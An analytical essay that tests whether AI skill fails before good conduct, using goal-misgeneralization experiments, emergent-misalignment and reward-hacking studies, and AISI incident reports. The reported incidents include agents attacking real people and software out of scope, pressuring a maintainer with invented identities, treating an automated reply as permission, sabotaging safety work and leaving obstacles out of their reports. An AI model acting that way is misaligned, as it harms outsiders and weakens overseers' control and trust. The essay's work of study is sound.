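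Suppose an agent fails at a step on 30 percent of its tries and breaks a rule on 5 percent of them. On any single try, its skill is far more fragile than its conduct. But the agent can tell when a step has failed and may try up to three times, whereas it does not notice when it has broken a rule. If all these events are independent, the chance that it never completes the step falls to 2.7 percent, and the chance that it breaks a rule at least once rises to almost 7 percent. By the inequality above, it breaks a rule and still completes the step in at least 4 percent of cases. Retrying does not have this effect if the agent's failures of skill are systematic, because it then fails in the same way each time.

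The retry heuristic can also cause the misconduct. A program receives "access denied" as an error message, much like "file not found", and trying another way is a sensible response to a missing file. OpenAI's agents did much the same when they turned to Hugging Face's systems. This misconduct doesn't require a general procedure for reasoning about goals, only persistence that carries over to new situations better than the agent's respect for limits does.

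### Knowing what is good and bringing it about

Some researchers think the opposite of Soares, that good conduct will carry over to new situations better than skill. Beren Millidge argues this in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He had come across a passing conjecture in a paper on training language models that reward models usually generalize better than the models that write answers. Reward models are networks that learn to score answers as people would, and developers use them to train other models.

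Millidge points out that a reward model is often only a small addition to a large language model, sometimes a single layer, and that developers rarely put much effort into training it. This suggests that once a network understands the world, it needs little more to learn to judge situations. Millidge adds that people love to discuss values, so models can learn them from a great deal of text. Millidge thinks language models' ethical judgements are already not obviously worse than people's.

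Judging is also generally easier than doing. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a critic can recognise a bad film without being able to direct a good one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Millidge thinks that very few human problems come from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones, and that nearly all come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it.

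If this is right, a system's values can cover actions well beyond its abilities. Most people don't know how to create a deadly plague, but they know they are against it. An AI could learn the same attitude long before it learned any dangerous biology.

Millidge also points out that conduct has a safe fallback and skill does not. A system that is unsure whether an action is good can assume it is bad and not do it, but assuming the worst won't help a system build a bridge if it is unsure how. If a brittle system's sense of right and wrong failed in an unfamiliar situation, this fallback could make it stop before it used its skills to do wrong.

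But this fallback works only if a system can detect its own uncertainty, and KataGo's confident mistakes show that it may not be able to. Developers can avoid this problem with a fixed list of permitted actions. If the hospital's agent can order only from approved suppliers, it doesn't have to detect that a shortage is unusual, because the software blocks all other actions. However, the agent will often stop when it could have done something useful, which gives the hospital a reason to lengthen the list.

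Another problem with the comparison to proofs is that a mathematician can check a proof one line at a time, but nobody can check a plan that way if its effects will unfold over years. Even afterwards, people often can't tell where such a plan went wrong. Millidge himself warns that reward models have weak spots, which a system might find if developers trained it only to get the highest score. Even if a reward model wrongly approves only one bad plan in a thousand, a system that submits a thousand different bad plans will probably get at least one approved.

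Millidge also says that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system, as opposed to teaching it about them. Most of his reasons concern how easily a system can learn to recognise what people value, which Soares agrees systems will be able to do. But a system could know what people value without acting on it, just as fraudsters usually know that fraud is wrong. This knowledge supports the sixth premise only if the system keeps acting on it in unfamiliar situations for at least as long as its skill lasts.

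### Does evolution tell us anything about AI?

Critics of the evolutionary analogy argue that humanity's leap had a cause that does not exist in AI development. Most animals learn a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and their offspring inherit only small genetic changes. Humans began to use culture to pass on what they learned.

By one critic's rough calculation, a brain making two small learning adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reached the next generation, culture would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The leap in human ability came from passing on learning that had previously been lost. Developers do not discard billions of lifetimes' worth of a model's learning, so they have no comparable loss to recover.

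The same critic argues that condom use isn't an example of a trained system going wrong in a new situation, because each person's brain learns from scratch in the surroundings where that person grows up. Modern people and their distant ancestors on the savannah are therefore more like two separately trained models than like one model before and after a distribution shift.

Developers can also describe what they want much more precisely than evolution could. Genes could encourage useful behaviour only through crude signals such as sweetness and pain, and sweetness became a poor guide to nutrition once foods like ice cream existed. A developer can write pages about honesty and train a model that understands them. Aims based on concepts should survive changes that would misdirect aims based on sensations, although a good description does not guarantee that the model will act on it.

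These objections seriously weaken the evidence from evolution. At most, it shows that skill can outlast the behaviour that selection favoured, not how likely this is in AI. The comparison is still somewhat relevant to systems that keep learning after release, because later experience could change what they pursue, much as growing up in a modern city changes what people pursue. The argument about logarithms and flattery doesn't depend on evolution.

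Critics also doubt that AI will improve in one great leap. If it improves gradually, developers can test and extend a system's good conduct with each new version. The critic who made the calculation listed eight methods for improving alignment and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better use of computing power, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance, only problems that ordinary engineering could solve. One reader replied that these were small advances and that the worry was about much larger ones. The critic also accepted that progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data. Collecting data seemed riskier to the critic because models get their values mostly from data.

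Gradual progress would not make the sixth premise true, because at each step skill could still survive in slightly more new situations than good conduct. But skilled misconduct would then probably appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. That supports titotal's hope for warnings more than it supports the premise.

### Pointing a model at what it already knows

Another reply to Soares is that a language model learns what it needs to know for good conduct in the course of becoming skilled, including what people want and what they consider harmful. To make it behave well, developers need only train it to act on that knowledge. This may be cheap. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while training it further to write summaries that people liked cost only thousands.

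This reply is also the best reason to think that skill and good conduct will fail together. If both depend on the same understanding of the world, a gap in that understanding should damage both. An agent that doesn't understand what a hospital is can't plan an effective attack on one or see why attacking one would be wrong.

But the overlap is only partial. An agent needs to understand software to break into a server, but to know whether it should leave the server alone, it also needs to know who owns it and what they allow. The same software runs everywhere, while ownership and permission depend on contracts, local laws and instructions that the agent may never have seen. In unfamiliar surroundings, an agent could therefore still understand the software but no longer know the limits. Shared knowledge makes skilled misconduct rarer than it would be if skill and conduct failed independently,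 but does not eliminate it.

Other replies concern what people build. A program that designs computer chips or simulates physics may be very skilled without pursuing any goal in the wider world, so it has few opportunities for misconduct of its own. Developers can also use capable systems to supervise others, helped by the ability to look inside the supervised system and test it in simulated situations. Both replies are reasonable, but these approaches protect people by limiting what a skilled system does, not by making its skill fail, so they would work just as well if the system weren't brittle.

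### How long a system works between corrections

The two sides may be describing systems with different amounts of autonomy. One proposal for reconciling them starts from three activities that together produce open-ended progress: generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and building on those. Human groups do all three. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero could do all three in Go because the rules determined who had won. But when a person works with a chatbot, the chatbot mostly supplies ideas, and the person decides which are good and what to do with them.

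While people choose which new ideas to keep, they see each one before it takes effect and can object. As Millidge argues, people's preferences usually extend further than the system's abilities, so good conduct can stay ahead of skill. A system that tries things, tests them and keeps what works by itself creates its own distribution shift, because it keeps discovering options that nobody had in mind when training its conduct. Its skill survives the shift because this process is useful in any orderly world, but there is no equally general test for whether an option is good.

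The proposal illustrates this with an imaginary designer who created humans 100,000 years ago. She gave them drives that suited life in Africa then, tested them there and left. When she returns today, she finds video games, hormonal contraception and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Whether this pleases or horrifies her depends on what she wanted, but it will surprise her. AI developers have better tools than she did and can check on their systems more often. How surprised they are will depend partly on how much a system does between checks.

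When this proposal appeared, a language model could build on its discoveries only within a single session, so people still had to do much of the selecting and accumulating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further and did all three activities. They devised ways to break in, found out which ones worked and shared them with one another. This was still a limited case, because their neural networks did not change.

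On this view, brittleness may protect good conduct indirectly. A system that often gets stuck has to ask for help, and the people who help it can see what it has been doing. This protection weakens as agents learn to recover from their own failures, even if their conduct doesn't get worse. A good record on familiar work weakens it too. After a year of faultless orders, the hospital's pharmacist may stop checking the agent's work, and the first serious shortage may come after that.

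## What do experiments show about which fails first, skill or good conduct?

The sixth premise rules out skilled misconduct in any unfamiliar situation, so one clear counterexample refutes it as a universal rule. Researchers produced one with a simple video game. It is harder to tell how common such cases are in the language models of 2026, and the evidence is mixed.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other hazards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent saw only the screen and earned a reward only for touching the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

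The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided hazards and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. This is a harmless case of skilled misconduct, because the agent kept its skill but no longer did what its developers wanted. It happened even though the reward had been correct throughout and had never been given for running right.

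Running right is a heuristic that earned as much reward during training as looking for the coin would have, and it was apparently easier to learn. To check that the agent wasn't just heading for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right.

The agent's network also has a part called the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and helps to train the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The part that chooses moves had instead learned to go right. This mismatch would be odd in an agent with one explicit goal, and suggests one made of heuristics. The agent stayed competent and did the wrong thing when its surroundings changed, although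 the brittleness argument assumes that such systems become harmless.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. This is weak evidence that the agent was looking for the coin, because most of the coins were on the way. A crude program that only moved right, jumping or ducking at random, got the coin in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with one that treats the coin as invisible, and found that theirs missed the coin slightly less often. The coin may therefore have had a small influence.

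When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. The same remedy was slower to work in a maze where an agent had learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a gradually larger region around that corner, but the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, probably because the corner was still a fairly good guide to where the cheese was.

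Developers also need to know what to vary. In these experiments, the researchers knew the misleading pattern because they had put it there. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. That choice was wrong only if the developers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training gave the agent no way to tell which mattered.

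Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, tried a remedy. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and produced two guesses about its goal, getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them. After more practice, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels, compared with 65.4 percent for a version that pursued both guesses without human input. The company was testing its own unpublished method. The agent had also practised on the new kind of level, so the result doesn't show that it would cope with a change it had never seen. It does suggest that the original agent was missing very little information.

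### One agent, two kinds of failure

The CoinRun agent stopped pursuing the intended goal but kept its skill. A different change to its surroundings might have had the opposite effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed both results in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. During training, an expert partner always visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

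When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Its skill had failed, but it did nothing worse than waste time. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always took the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles to the wrong spheres, even though it could see that it was losing points. It finished with a score well below zero, whereas an agent that stood still would have scored about zero.

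Whether skill or good conduct fails first therefore depends on what changes. An upside-down view interferes with almost everything the agent does, whereas a bad partner leaves the landscape the same and changes only whether following is a good idea. The sixth premise would be true only if changes of the second kind never happened on their own, but in ordinary work they often do. For example, a company can change who may approve a payment without changing the payment software.

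Shah and colleagues also avoid the question of whether such systems really have goals. They define goal misgeneralization as a system competently doing some other task in new conditions even though it is capable of the intended one, perhaps after brief retraining. They found a trivial example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten conversations in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before working out a sum. When they then gave it the sum 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering correctly. It could still do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask a question first whether or not it needed to.

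In another of their experiments, an agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent chopped too poorly to run out of trees, so getting better at chopping always earned it more points. Once it chopped well, it cut down nearly everything and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where an empty forest could not regrow, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

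The tree experiment is a small-scale example of the brittleness argument. The agent's clumsiness protected the forest until the agent improved, and that improvement also created the unfamiliar situation in which its behaviour did harm. Nothing in the agent's earlier record would have pointed to this harm, because chopping faster had always been the right thing to do.

These examples show that skilled misconduct happens, but they give little evidence of how often, because Shah and colleagues looked for cases in which a system kept obvious skills and behaved badly, and left out cases in which it lost those skills.

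### Bad lessons that spread

Large language models learn their conduct from far more varied material than a game agent does. This variety might make each piece of good conduct sturdier, but it does not seem to reliably keep damage to one piece from spreading to others. In work on "emergent misalignment", Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code, a narrow form of misbehaviour, could also start behaving badly in areas unrelated to code.

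Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI, 2026). On scales from 0 to 1, its scores on two medical tests fell by 0.35 and 0.30, as intended. Its scores also fell in two areas the training did not cover, by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment and by 0.46 on questions about its own goals and preferences.

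This result is hard to place in the two-by-two table of skill and conduct. Conduct clearly failed in areas far from the harmful training, but Jagadeesh and colleagues do not report whether the damaged model was still as good at mathematics or programming, so we don't know whether skill failed too. The model also had to be trained badly first, whereas the sixth premise is about systems that start out well behaved and then run into something new.

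The result is more useful as evidence about how models store good conduct. If good conduct consisted of many separate heuristics, such as one for medicine and another for computer security, training on bad medical advice should have damaged only the medical one. One explanation for the wider damage is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and later training selects one of them. Training on bad advice would then strengthen a character who behaves badly everywhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work that found patterns of internal activity corresponding to such characters. Strengthening those patterns increased misconduct on a wide range of tasks.

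A second 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closer to testing the premise. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models first learned facts about reward hacking and then trained on tasks where they could cheat in this way. They reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Learning to cheat takes skill, so the models were becoming more skilled as their conduct got worse. This looks like skilled misconduct, although attempts at sabotage aren't always competent.

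Models that are told to misbehave during training are less likely to misbehave unprompted later, and an intervention of this type reduced the wider misconduct in the Anthropic study. Perhaps a model that is told to cheat learns to follow instructions, rather than learning to be a cheat as it would if it cheated on its own initiative. If so, the spread of misconduct depends partly on how the model interprets its own behaviour, which developers can influence to some extent.

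### Can good lessons spread too?

If bad conduct can spread from one area to many, good conduct might do the same. That would support the sixth premise, because a system's good conduct would be more likely to extend as far as its skill. OpenAI published two tests of this idea in 2026, and their results differed.

The first is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later training on reasoning. The researchers started with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions. One was trained on 230,000 documents, such as news reports and film plots, in which AI systems faced a temptation and behaved well. Another was trained on the same number of documents in which they behaved badly. The third had no midtraining. The researchers then trained all three on mathematics, programming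 and other reasoning questions, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version that had read about good behaviour did best and the version that had read about bad behaviour did worst. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. In conversation tests further from the documents, these two versions scored about the same on all but two. The version that had read about good behaviour did better on one of those, a blackmail scenario, but worse on the other. When the models acted as agents, for example on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, all three versions had about the same average scores.

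The three versions were equally good at difficult science questions and competitive programming. The lesson about conduct faded, but these results don't show that skill would have carried further, because the skill tests were close to what the models had trained on. The bad lesson also faded, which would be surprising if good conduct were especially fragile.

A less prominent result favours the sixth premise. On every conversation test except the blackmail scenario, the models' conduct improved as they trained on reasoning, even though that training rewarded only correct answers. One would expect this if skill and good conduct draw on a shared understanding of the world. It could also have happened because the models got better at recognising tests, a possibility the researchers did not check.

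In the second study, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for its own behaviour instead of having it read about the behaviour of others. They used a language model to write realistic conversations in twelve fields, including law, education and engineering. Each conversation tested one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or caution about irreversible mistakes. These conversations replaced 5 percent of the model's usual reinforcement learning data. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

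The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on 3. In a stricter version, where the extra conversations were all about health and none of the tests were, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which still leaves a lot of cheating.

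The model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 71.5 to 76.2 percent, and its score on a test of realistic software engineering rose from 23.4 to 30.5 percent. This puts the result in the best cell of the table, where skill and good conduct are both maintained.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested other explanations for the improvement. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, conduct did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they tried, so the reward seems to matter more than the topics. The trained model refused more requests on the conduct tests, 23.9 percent against 13.2 percent, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only questions that both models had answered. The improvement was smaller on tests built from real users' conversations, averaging 3.6 points, which may be a more realistic figure.

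The training also made good conduct harder to undo. Standing instructions to play a careless medical adviser cut the comparison model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. After further training on bad medical advice, the trained model's score on questions about its own goals dropped by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The second comparison is less fair than the first, because any long reinforcement learning run might have had a similar effect.

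The two OpenAI studies may have produced conflicting results because models learn good behaviour less well from reading about it than from being rewarded for it. The studies also used different models and tests, so it's hard to be sure. The more important limit for the sixth premise is that both studies report averages. A model that behaves better on 44 of 53 tests will probably commit skilled misconduct less often, but the premise is that it never will.

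### Ten runs out of 122

Unlike these studies, an AISI test in July 2026 unintentionally put capable agents within reach of real people. To compare two simulated computer networks, AISI ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

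Two models took all 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. These counts are less reliable than they look, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

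In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm.

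These runs don't fit neatly into the two-by-two table. The agent's conduct failed, but its skill held for much of the way. It researched the people it was dealing with and kept up its effort over many steps, then failed to convince a wary person. That last failure gives some support to the brittleness argument, because persuading a stranger is the sort of task that gives an agent little quick feedback. But AISI also reports that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert. With a less careful maintainer, the same behaviour would have counted as skilled misconduct.

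It is also unclear what went wrong with the agents' conduct. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. That may have pushed it toward drastic measures, although some agents with the instructions they needed also took such measures. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. That expectation was reasonable if good conduct carries over to new situations, but it turned out to be wrong.

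AISI is not certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. An agent that mistook the whole internet for part of the exercise may have had acceptable values and a false belief about where it was. The maintainer would have faced the same malicious code either way, but the difference matters for the sixth premise, because a false belief about one's surroundings is partly a failure of skill. If the agents did make this mistake, it evidently did not stop them from acting.

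### Attempted attacks and completed ones

In September, AISI studied the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, where no attack could reach a live system, and again switched off the developer's filters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

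Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking before acting is a good heuristic, and Astra kept following it in the new situation. But asking is meant to let somebody refuse, and nobody was there to do so. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun kept running right after the coin had moved.

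The gap between 29.2 and 6.3 percent seems to show that Astra's conduct was worse than Sol's. But a completed attack requires an agent that attempts it and is good enough to finish it:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

AISI's results would have been almost the same if the two models had behaved equally badly and differed only in skill. This would be the case if both had attempted an attack in 30 percent of their runs, and Sol had finished 21 percent of its attempts and Astra 97 percent.

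Greater skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also reports that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the earlier models, whether or not it completed an attack. But skill likely accounts for some of the gap. In AISI's separate hardened network test, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. If lack of skill kept Sol's figure low, brittleness provided real protection, and one new generation of models removed much of it.

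In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This is compatible with AISI's result, because a model may break rules less often across all its work but more often in a long and difficult security task, which a developer's average would not show. The average is the better guide to everyday use, but rare and difficult tasks matter more for the risk of catastrophe.

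The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend in skill. Its median time to break into the hardened network was 15.4 hours, down from GPT-6 Astra's 42.6, according to Help Net Security. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If skill rises while conduct stays the same, more of the misconduct will be skilled.

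### Scoring the same run twice

Measuring how often skilled misconduct happens requires scoring skill and conduct in the same runs, because separate scores don't show how often the two kinds of failure occur together.

Even CoinRun has this problem. The agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues missed the coin in about 41 percent of levels, but that figure includes levels where it died or got stuck on the way. Langosco and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure, but they measured deaths and stuck agents in levels like those in training, and missed coins in levels where the coin had moved. The table classifies the main results and shows whether the researchers measured skill and conduct under the same change.

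| Result | Skill | Good conduct | Skill measured under the same change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved | Held | Failed | Observed, but not scored separately |
| Sphere agent, view upside down | Failed | No coherent behaviour to judge | Yes |
| Sphere agent, misleading partner | Held | Failed | Yes |
| Training on bad medical advice | Unknown outside medicine | Failed | No |
| Learning to cheat on tasks | Grew at cheating | Failed | Partly |
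| Reading about good or bad AI behaviour | Held on standard tests | Little lasting effect either way | No |
| Rewards for beneficial traits | Improved on standard tests | Improved on most tests | No |
| AISI's runs in July | Held until people had to be persuaded | Failed in 10 of 122 runs | Yes, in individual cases |
| AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra | Held in 29.2% of runs | Failed in those runs | Yes, for completed attacks |

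The language-model studies with the most encouraging results on conduct measured skill only on ordinary exams. The studies that observed both together were mostly designed to find misconduct, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. A direct test of the premise would give a model the same kind of task in familiar and unfamiliar settings and score every run on both whether the model finished and whether it stayed within its limits. AISI's simulation comes closest, because a completed unauthorised attack is both a success and a violation. A full comparison would also need the share of runs in which a model tried to attack and failed, and the share in which it finished its assigned task without breaking a rule.

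Unlike the CoinRun agent, the newest models may recognise that they are in a test. AISI considers this the main limitation of its simulation. If a model believes nothing is real, it may attack more freely than it would outside the test, which would make the 29.2 percent too high. Models may also behave better than usual when they believe someone is grading their conduct, which would inflate reassuring scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. A few days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.
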